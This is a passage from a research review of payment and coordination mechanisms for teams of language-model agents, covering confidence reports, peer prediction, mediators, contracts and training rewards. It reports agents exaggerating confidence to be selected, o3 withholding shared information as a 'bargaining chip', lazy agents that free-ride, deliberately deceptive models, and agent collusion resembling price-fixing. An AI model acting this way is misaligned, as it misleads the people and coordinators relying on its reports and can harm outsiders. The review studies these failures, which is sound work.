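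These beliefs were inaccurate on the web task. Their mean squared error was 0.414, whereas an agent that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The DeepSeek agents did well, at 0.138, but both Qwen models were above 0.5. Even if every agent had reported its beliefs honestly, the coordinator would have received mostly bad estimates.

### Reports without a calculator

The researchers then showed each model its frozen material and asked for a final confidence under one of three descriptions. The first mentioned no payoff, the second offered a benefit for being selected, and the third added a Brier score to that benefit. They collected 1,200 reports under each description.

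When agents were paid for being selected, their average confidence was 0.218 higher than when the prompt mentioned no payoff. Of the agents whose frozen confidence was too low to win a place, 95.8% crossed the cutoff. Adding the Brier score reduced the rise in confidence to 0.070, but 51.6% of those agents still crossed the cutoff.

The Brier score shouldn't have deterred an agent maximising its payoff, because with a place worth 1 and the score weighted at 1, the penalty for exaggerating could never exceed the gain from being selected. The models that held back were therefore not maximising their payoff. The mention of an accuracy score may have made them more cautious.

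Individual reports were also noisy. When Zhou and colleagues asked the agents again without any payoff, the new reports differed from the frozen ones by 0.185 on average, although no eligible agent crossed the cutoff. More importantly, they did not test either of the rules that cancel the selection benefit in this unaided form, so their experiments do not show whether a model that only reads a description of APSM would report honestly.

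There seems to be no independent replication yet, but Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, found similar exaggeration in a different setting. Their agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, and the user finds out only afterwards whether the agent succeeded. The researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any exaggeration. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

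Arghal and colleagues also gave the model real mathematics questions without telling it the odds. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by 0.192 inside it. The difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 outside the game to 0.139 inside it. This smaller difference is worse for a coordinator than the added overconfidence, because a coordinator can subtract a constant exaggeration but can't recover information missing from the reports. The researchers calculate that 71% of what users lost to the model's misreporting in the simpler version of the game was due to missing information, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not have avoided that part of the loss.

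*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) shows that, in theory, a coordinator can correct for exaggeration under a scoring rule by raising its selection threshold. The exaggeration is predictable enough that a suitably high threshold selects the same agents as honest reports would. If selection is worth 0.10 and the Brier score has a weight of 1, an agent will exaggerate by up to about 0.32, so a threshold of 0.92 admits roughly the agents with beliefs above 0.60. But this method requires every agent to exaggerate as far as is profitable, and the models in these experiments did not. It also could not work in the web task, where selection was worth so much that the threshold would have to be above 1.

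### Reports with a calculator

In the next experiment, the model could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report. The tool did not mark the best report, and the model still chose what to submit, but it could do well by finding the largest number in a short table. The permitted reports were the model's own frozen belief, five fixed values between 0.01 and 0.99, and the values just above and just below each rival's report. The prompt also showed the model its frozen belief.

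The next table compares the results on the web task. An exact match means the coordinator chose the same two agents, in the same order, as it would have from the frozen beliefs.

| Payment rule | Calculator | Mean distance from frozen belief | Eligible agents that crossed | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoff | No | 0.185 | 0.0% | not reported |
| Selection benefit only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | not reported |
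| Selection benefit and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | not reported |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Brier score, benefit cancelled | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| APSM | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the rule that left the selection benefit in place, models exaggerated more with the calculator than without it. The two prompts differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the direction makes sense because exaggerating raised their payoffs and the calculator let them see this. When the coordinator cancelled the benefit, models with the calculator reported almost exactly what they believed. The calculator seems to make models follow the payoffs, even when they reward exaggeration.

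Models need this help because they are bad at working out expected payoffs themselves. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open models chose between answering a question and giving up points to consult an expert. In a numbers-only version, the prompt stated the accuracy of each option and the points deducted for consulting, and the models picked the better option in 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Always picking the same option would have been right in 50%. When the prompt gave the expected score of each option, the models were right in 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. The calculator is probably a large part of why reports under APSM were nearly honest.

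Cancelling the benefit alone removed most of the distortion, and this simpler rule beat the full mechanism, APSM, on two measures. Reports were closer to the frozen beliefs, and the exact-match rate was 7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5 points). The models also chose a report with the highest payoff in the table more often, 93.7% of the time compared with 86.7% under APSM. With the benefit cancelled, the payoff depends only on the distance between report and belief. APSM adds a credit and a charge that vary with the ranking and widen the range of payoffs, so a small error in the report may look negligible beside the larger differences elsewhere in the table.

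APSM had fewer crossings, as its designers intended, but crossings account for only some of its mismatches. It missed the exact match on 29 of 200 queries but had at most ten crossings (0.8% of no more than 1,200 reports). In most of the 29 queries, then, either the two winners swapped places or an agent that should have won reported too little.

APSM's reports also had a slightly lower squared error than those under the simpler rule, 0.403 against 0.412. The frozen beliefs themselves had a squared error of 0.414, and an agent that departs from a bad estimate can become more accurate by luck, so the lower error is not a sign of greater honesty.

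### What a payoff-maximising program did

Zhou and colleagues' other results come from a replay, in which a program took the frozen beliefs and submitted whichever permitted report had the highest expected payoff. Because no language model chose a report, the replay can show what the rules reward and how much damage exaggeration does, but not how models behave.

All the payment results for the database task are of this kind. When agents were paid by a Brier score but still benefited from being selected, the two reports that the coordinator passed on met the benchmark's standard for a successful diagnosis in 62.7% of cases. Under APSM the figure was 90.7%, the same as if the coordinator had read the agents' beliefs directly. The effect was largest for failures with two causes, where the top-ranked finding was correct 48% of the time when agents exaggerated and every time when they did not.

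The program also reported honestly under the simpler rule, so APSM showed no advantage in the replay as long as the program calculated exactly. To look for an advantage, the researchers added random errors to the payoffs that the program compared. With a typical error of 0.05, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2% under APSM. The weight of the Brier score had to be raised to around eight times its original value to make up most of the difference. This supports the theoretical claim that APSM penalizes consequential lies more heavily. But random errors are only a guess at how a language model goes wrong, and when real models used the calculator, they reproduced the honest selection less often under APSM.

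The replay also tested what happens when the coordinator misjudges the value of a place. With an error of 5% in either direction, the exact-match rate fell from 100% to 46.5% under APSM and to about 15% under the simpler rule. The pivot charge limited the drop, as the theory predicts, but even with APSM the coordinator would make the wrong selection more than half the time, and few coordinators would know that value to within 5%.

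Rare audits made the transfers much more variable. When the coordinator checked each agent with a probability of 10%, the variance of the transfers was 15.4 times as high as with constant checking on the web task, and 30.1 times as high on the database task. In just over half the rounds, it checked nobody. The researchers held the reports fixed while they varied the audit rate, so these figures describe the payments, not how a model would react to them.

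The researchers also used a method in which agents discuss their answers and revise their confidence, which cut the squared error of the agents' beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198. But the documents that the coordinator selected became less relevant, with their score on a standard ranking measure falling from 0.453 to 0.364. Discussion can bring every agent's confidence closer to the average success rate while obscuring the differences between agents that a coordinator needs to fill two places.

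### Scoring agents against one another

All these payment rules need someone to check whether an answer was right. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that works without this check. One model, the generator, answers multiple-choice questions. Three others, the discriminators, each judge whether an answer is correct. The system rewards the discriminators based on how their verdicts relate to one another's, and the generator for agreeing with their majority. All four models are small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

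The score for a pair of discriminators comes from a table of their verdicts. Let *a* be the number of answers that both call correct, *d* the number that both call incorrect, and *b* and *c* the numbers for the two ways of disagreeing. The system computes

*a · d − b · c*

separately for each half of a batch of eight questions and multiplies the two results. If the discriminators agree on all four answers in each half, and call two correct and two incorrect, each half yields 4 and the pair earns 16. If both call everything correct, *d* is zero and they earn nothing, so the formula removes the simplest way to cheat at output agreement. It also suits small batches. As *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains, a handful of tasks can give an unbiased estimate of this measure of shared information, which is impossible for the more familiar Shannon measure.

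Chen and colleagues prove that honest verdicts maximise a discriminator's expected reward, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that the discriminators' verdicts are independent given the truth, and the researchers argue that this holds because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistakes. One discriminator was the same model as the generator, and another was a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen one.

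Under this formula, agents can also still earn more by sharing a shortcut than by reporting honestly. In the earlier example of two agents inspecting code for security flaws, honest inspectors who are right 80% of the time would earn about 1.2 per batch on average. If both based their reports on whether the file has an even number of lines, they would earn 9.

The researchers never told the models about these rewards. They extracted the probabilities that each model gave to its possible verdicts, and an algorithm adjusted those probabilities over ten rounds according to the reward, without changing the model's weights. The experiment therefore provides evidence about a way of combining verdicts, but not about how models respond to incentives.

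The method worked well for combining verdicts. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of school science questions (ARC), a broad test of knowledge (MMLU) and a set of very hard science questions (GPQA).

| Benchmark | Majority of initial verdicts | Best single discriminator at the start | Best rival method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.2 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
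| ARC-Challenge | 70.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 9.2 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

Much of the gain over the initial majority came from matching the best member's accuracy, which accounts for 12 of the 16 percentage points on ARC-Challenge. The rest is an improvement over any single model, though the final accuracy on GPQA was still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

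The gains are doubtful evidence of honesty. Chen and colleagues define an honest discriminator as one that reports its own private judgment. If the initial verdicts were already honest, an incentive for honesty should have left both the verdicts and their accuracy unchanged. As the researchers suggest, the procedure may have drawn out knowledge that the initial verdicts failed to express. But they measured accuracy and agreement, not whether a verdict matched a separately established belief, and their results fit equally well with weaker models moving towards stronger ones. The procedure can also move models towards a wrong answer. In one of the researchers' examples, two of the three discriminators rightly rejected an answer about the cracks in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but all three accepted it after the procedure.

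This is a wider problem with peer prediction. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) observes that earlier work typically assumes honest reporting, and studies deliberate tampering instead. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, also come closer to a test of honesty, because they included models deliberately made deceptive. They scored an answer by how much it helped a third model predict other models' answers. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the model evaluating them, an ordinary judge did worse than chance, while the peer-prediction score still favoured honest answers. Their scoring rule differs from that of Chen and colleagues, so the result supports the general approach but does not replicate the earlier experiment.

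### What a stated payoff can show

The payoffs in the APSM experiments were only text in a prompt, and such text does not always affect what models do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and stated a penalty for a wrong one, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right.

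You et al. similarly found that models consulted the expert even when the fee was so high that doing so was certain to score worse than answering alone. The seven models did this in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 did so on more than half the questions.

These results are compatible with the exaggeration that Zhou and colleagues found. When the highest number is selected, the description makes the profitable response obvious, whereas deciding when to abstain or consult takes a calculation. Stated payoffs may change models' behavior mainly when the description suggests what to do. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used different models and prompts.

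Promising language models money does not seem to improve their work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models payment for correct answers on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus, and found no detectable effect on accuracy. However, they capped the length of each response, which limited how much extra effort the models could make. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a promise of money raised the motivation that a small Mistral model reported beforehand but slightly lowered its performance. There is little evidence, then, that a coordinator can solve moral hazard by describing a bonus in the prompt.

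In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models estimated how reliable another player's reports were. Telling them that their estimates would be scored with a proper scoring rule, without showing them whether a report had been true, made results worse in most cases. One model's estimate stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Agents that are rarely audited would often be in a similar position.

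Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that it is hard to justify assuming that a language model has any particular preferences, and hard to offer it a credible incentive in a simulation. They instead compared the probabilities that models stated for a medical diagnosis with the decisions the same models made separately. The decisions contained some information about the patient's condition that the stated probabilities lacked, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. A frozen confidence may also omit some of the information a model would act on.

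None of these experiments shows that a transfer would restrain a model that never reads about it. The finding about exaggeration carries over to real systems more easily than the remedy does, because telling a model that only confident findings will count is enough to cause exaggeration, while the remedy worked in an experiment where each model could look up the payoff of every possible report. A developer who controls the prompts may find it simpler not to mention selection at all. In Zhou and colleagues' no-payoff condition, none of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. This precaution would not help if training had already rewarded the model for being selected.

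## Game experiments with mediators, contracts and rule-setting planners

A mediator needs only the right to act for agents, so it does not depend on them reporting honestly. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models would give a mediator that right and whether the models could write a good rule for it to follow. They also tested binding contracts and two arrangements with no central party.

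The experiments used six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. Every model was prompted to maximise its own points.

The prisoner's dilemma was one of four games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, including anyone who put in nothing. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to a second player, whose business quadruples it, and the second player decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If not, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so selfish sellers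 end up at $2.

The researchers ran every combination of models three times in most conditions and collected more than 50,000 decisions in total. They gave the actions neutral labels to make models less likely to repeat training text about famous games, but Gemini still recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

### How the agents wrote the rules

Each player first proposed a mediator by listing what the mediator would do for the players who delegated, depending on how many did. The players then read all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals took effect, with a random draw for ties. Each player then chose whether to delegate or play for itself.

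Contracts were proposed and voted on in the same way. A contract set a payment for each action, which the player either received from the others or paid to them, so it moved points between players without creating any. It took effect only if every player signed it. Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma gives anyone who cooperates 2 points from the other player. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A mediator gives a weaker incentive, because delegating beats defecting only if the other player delegates too.

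The arrangements without a central party relied on records of players' past actions. Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each player saw its new partner's recent games. An extended version of reputation also showed the recent games of the partner's earlier opponents, which can help a player tell an unprovoked defection from retaliation.

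### Results in mixed groups

The table shows the average payoff, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection among the models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
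| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not computed |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned the least of the six models.

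Reputation did poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving them more history did not help. Tewolde and colleagues had proved that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the large differences in the table come from how the models used each mechanism.

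Contracts scored higher than mediation on average, but nearly all of the difference came from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms scored within 0.05 of each other, and contracts scored slightly lower in the trust game.

Mediation lagged in mixed groups partly because the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate even when the mediator was good. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as its best choice, but it still put some probability on other actions to stay unpredictable. GPT-4o's average score with mediators was 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

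Some proposed rules were also faulty. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals by GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2. The vote could filter out bad rules, since one good proposal was often enough, but players agreed on a mediator less often in the public goods game than in the other games.

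A third player makes each of these failures more damaging. If four of the six models always delegated and two never did, 44% of all possible pairs would consist entirely of delegators, but only 30% of trios. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates would therefore fail in most trios.

Contracts suited the weaker models better than mediators did. Players signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator, and a good contract made the decision that followed easy because cooperating earned more points whatever the others did. But payments can make the outcome unequal. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned had everyone defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both figures are uncertain, but they illustrate how a contract can raise the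 group's total while leaving one member worse off than with no contract.

### What selection changed

The averages above give each of the six models an equal share of the population. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share grew or shrank according to its payoff against the current mix. They could not run this simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

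The average payoff rose to about 1 with repetition, mediation or contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. So competition between models improved the outcome only where the rules already rewarded cooperation.

The population in this simulation improved because it lost the models that handled the mechanism badly, not because any model learned. GPT-4o would still have earned only 0.25 in the final population with mediators. A developer who picks every agent in a system can select models this way, but a platform that admits other companies' agents may have to accept a mixed group.

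Selection also removed most of mediation's advantage over repetition, which needs no central party. On this evidence, a mediator is most useful when some agents are unreliable or when agents will not meet again.

The mediator in these games was a fixed public rule whose only input was the number of players who had delegated. It did not use messages or evaluations of the players, so no player could influence it through persuasion or deception. The results support giving a trusted third party the power to act, but they don't show that a language model would do well in that role.

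### A language model that sets taxes

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language-model planner sets income tax rates for 100 simulated workers. The planner and the workers all run on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each worker's prompt describes a persona, such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. A skill level drawn from US census data determines the worker's hourly wage. The workers choose how many hours to work, and the simulation pays the tax revenue back to them in equal shares.

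A worker's utility rises with after-tax income and falls with hours worked. In one version of the simulation, a worker also loses utility if the model playing that worker judges the taxes unsatisfactory. The planner tries to maximise

*Σ u_i / z_i*

where *u_i* is worker *i*'s utility and *z_i* is the worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives more weight to people who earn less.

The planner can change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points once per simulated tax year. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best rates so far. Its weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by using this record. It sees aggregate results but not the workers' messages, and its rates apply to everyone, so it cannot single out a worker for reward.

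With the seven US tax brackets, welfare under the planner's rates was 93% higher than under the 2024 federal rates. This is a weak baseline, because Congress did not design those rates to maximise this measure of welfare. The researchers also compared the planner with tax schedules based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives rates from how strongly people's incomes respond to taxation. The Saez schedules scored higher than the planner in both reported comparisons, although the researchers describe the planner in the abstract as improving on Saez's solutions. With seven brackets, welfare under the Saez schedule was 114% higher than under the federal rates.

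The researchers derived that schedule from the planner's own rates. They could not apply Saez's formula directly to seven brackets, so they varied the planner's rates on a grid and kept the best result. The comparison shows that the planner found good rates but missed better ones nearby. A coordinator that sets numerical rules might therefore do better if a language model proposed a starting point and an ordinary search program refined it.

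The planner also did better when tax years were long enough for workers to adjust. It reached 62% of the best welfare the researchers found with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with 128 steps, and longer years brought no further gain. Workers took about 120 steps to adjust their hours after a change, so a planner that acted sooner evaluated each rule on behaviour left over from the previous one. Changing the planner's prompt also affected welfare. The full prompt reached 85% in one test, but removing the instruction to settle on the best known rates cut this to 63%, and removing the instruction to explore cut it to 78%. A stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 98%.

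In a further experiment, the workers elected one of themselves as planner every tax year. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third had about 25% less utility. In a group of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare varied with the winner's policy. The main experiment avoids this problem by making the group's welfare the planner's goal. A company that runs a coordinator may have its own stake in the rules, as the elected workers did.

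Karten and colleagues list several simplifications: the workers' skills never change, their hours respond quickly, and nearly all the results come from one small model. The workers are also simulated people with assigned utility functions, so the experiment is better evidence of how well a model can search for rules than of how independent agents would respond to them.

### A designer that edits prompts

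Huh and Mohapatra tested a designer model that could edit the players' prompts and the rounds of talk but not the payoffs. Most of their experiments did not include it, and the tests that isolate its effect covered two games, each with two players.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, both get the worst outcome. The researchers asked the players to reach either outcome in which exactly one driver swerves. The players wrote sensible messages but often failed to settle who would swerve, even with more rounds of talk. Adding an untrained designer did not solve the problem. After the researchers trained the system, the players reached one of the target outcomes every time, and the designer's additions to the prompts were surprisingly small.

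Chicken suits a designer that can only give instructions. Once both players expect a particular driver to swerve, neither gains by doing something else, so the designer only needs to tell them who should swerve.

In a prisoner's dilemma test, Huh and Mohapatra told one player to aim for the equilibrium, which is mutual defection, and the other to aim for an outcome that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other. The players moved towards defection when trained without a designer, but cooperated when trained with one. However, they behaved similarly without a designer when each knew the other's goal, so the designer may have added little beyond that information.

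Any success of this kind is also hard to interpret. The designer adds text to the same prompt that gives a player its goal, so it can change what the model tries to do. The payoffs were unchanged, so each player could still have earned more by defecting. Cooperation then lasts only as long as the model follows the added text, which a developer can reasonably expect of its own agents but not of agents whose prompts another company controls.

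### When sharing costs nothing

In most of these games, agents have a reason to act against the group. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* to see whether agents would then cooperate.

Ten agents running on the same model each started with some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks to finish, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Messages were free and unlimited, and an agent that shared a piece kept its own copy. Finishing a task earned revenue for the agent that submitted it, so sharing did not change the sender's own revenue. The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue.

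A simple program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted tasks immediately finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which the researchers used as the maximum. To find out why models fell short of it, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one test, software sent all the requests, and the agents had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, the agents only had to ask and submit because software answered all the requests.

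They also tried three remedies in the ordinary setting. The first gave agents explicit steps, which were to request what they need, send what others request and submit as soon as possible. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 per piece, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The first three columns of numbers below give output as a percentage of the maximum, and the others give the change in output from the ordinary setting.

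| Model | Ordinary setting | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit steps | Bonus | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
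| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

General capability did not predict the results. OpenAI's o3 completed about a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Both models and GPT-5-mini did well when software answered requests and badly when the models had to answer, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that all three withheld information.

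The evidence for this is strong for o3. Of the private notes it wrote before acting, 39% contained language about withholding or bargaining, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. Nothing in the task called for bargaining, so o3 seems to have treated a shared job as a negotiation.

The conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary setting, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. Automating the requests also cut its output from 50% to 17% of the maximum, which would be surprising if reluctance to share were the main problem. With automated requests, its agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all four pieces. The number of automatic requests may have distracted them from their own work.

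The remedies did not always match the diagnoses either. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as expected for a model that withholds information, but o3 still finished only about half of the possible tasks. GPT-5-mini, which answered fewer than half of the requests it received, gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only from about 12 tasks to 25, while Claude did worse when information was hidden.

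A group can therefore fail even without conflicting incentives, either because a model acts as if incentives conflict when they don't or because it never turns a general instruction to cooperate into specific actions. Payments may help in the first case, but plain instructions are cheaper and helped all eight models at least a little. A developer could also have software deliver information instead of relying on agents to answer one another. With this change, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all exceeded 90% of the maximum, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse because its difficulty was in asking for information and submitting tasks.

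### What small games leave out

The players in Tewolde and colleagues' games could read every payoff in the prompt, had at most four actions to choose from, and knew that the software would enforce the winning rule. In the database task from the opening example, an agent does not know in advance what each finding is worth, and nobody can list every action that counts as cooperating. A mediator there would have to interpret what the agents say, and could get it wrong. Tewolde and colleagues also leave open how well their mechanisms would work in games with many steps, or with agents that developers have trained or equipped for strategic play.

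The payoffs also exclude effects on anyone who is not a player. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers cooperate by keeping their price at $5 instead of competing it down to $2. Mediators raised the sellers' score in that game from 0.06 to 0.67, but customers would regard this as price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents that disregard others can amount to collusion and lower overall welfare, and they advise caution in using their results. Coordinators that pay for reports face the same risk, because agents competing for places could use their own mediator or contract to agree on what to report. The guarantee behind APSM does not cover such agreements.

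## Training experiments with assigned rewards

In most of the experiments so far, payoffs were only text in a prompt. When agents are trained on rewards, the rule that divides a team's reward among them also affects what they learn.

### Dividing one result among several agents

A team usually gets a single result, such as a right or wrong answer. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, or each message, contributed to that result.

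In the database task, suppose the team's score is the share of lost speed that the repair restores. Agent A's finding about the missing index restores 0.5, agent B's finding about locks restores 0.3, and agent C's message is useless, so the team scores 0.8. A shared reward gives all three agents 0.8, and training then makes C's useless message more likely along with the other two. A difference reward instead pays agent *i*

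*D_i = G − G₋ᵢ*

where *G* is the team's result and *G₋ᵢ* is the result it would have had without agent *i*.

| Agent | Team's result without it | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent cannot influence *G₋ᵢ*, so any action that raises its difference reward raises the team's result by the same amount. APSM's pivot charge uses a similar comparison with the case where the agent is absent.

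Difference rewards fail to credit useful work when agents duplicate it. If C had also found the missing index, removing either A or C alone would not have lowered the team's result, so both would have received zero for a finding worth 0.5. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team, and would give A and C 0.25 each. But calculating it requires the team's result for every possible subset of agents, which is impractical for large teams.

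With language models, even the simple difference takes a lot of computation to measure, because later messages respond to earlier ones. Deleting A's message from the record does not show what B would have written without it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method that needs less computation, in which a language model estimates how the rest of the task would have gone. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes one that needs more, which tries several alternative messages at the same point and continues each until the team receives its final reward. In May 2026, Chenchen Zhang found only one method among 84 collected works that explicitly estimated what a single message contributed.

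The same idea can help with moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) replays a task with and without a costly query, and credits the query if it raised the later reward by more than it cost. It uses these credits to improve the agents' prompts, without changing the price of a query.

### Agents that let others do the work

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and individual rewards in groups of four small models with no coordinator. Each agent held one private number, and the group succeeded if any agent submitted all four in ascending order. With the shared reward, every agent received 1 if the group succeeded, minus up to a quarter for the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the group used. With the individual reward, an agent received something only if its own list was correct.

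Groups trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for those trained on individual rewards. Agents that earned individual rewards learned to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. Sending a number helps only the agents that receive it, so withholding it was the better strategy for an agent rewarded individually. In a second task, where agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones.

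A difference reward would probably have prevented the silence in the first task. The group cannot succeed if one number is missing, so each agent that shared its number would have earned full credit.

Jha and colleagues managed without any credit for individual agents. For each problem, their training method runs eight independent teams and gives everything that team *g* wrote the same score,

*A_g = (R_g − average reward) / standard deviation*

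where *R_g* is the team's reward. A habit that is equally common in good and bad teams gets no push on average, so useless messages stop benefiting from their teammates' success. This works only over many attempts, and it may work less well in larger teams, where one agent's message has less effect on the result. The evidence comes from two simple tasks, very small models and one training run per condition.

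Shared rewards can also produce agents that contribute nothing. Pina, De Silva and Artaud describe such "lazy agents" in multi-agent learning without language models in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023). To correct the problem, they look for a causal relation between what an agent observes and the team's reward, and penalise agents for which there is none.

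Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors the work and another carries out the reasoning. The agents take turns, and every turn receives the same reward, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often copied or summarised the planner's message, or wrote nothing. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Before training, both agents influenced each other substantially, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner.

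Training also lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from 75.0 to 74.4. Adding a prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised it to 75.6.

The researchers trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's training signal by its number of turns. If two attempts both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter attempt gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the longer one gets 1/4. Training therefore favours whatever shortens the exchange, including blank and copied replies. The researchers also say that the formula penalises short failures less than long ones. This seems to be a mistake, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger too, so the explanation works only for successful attempts.

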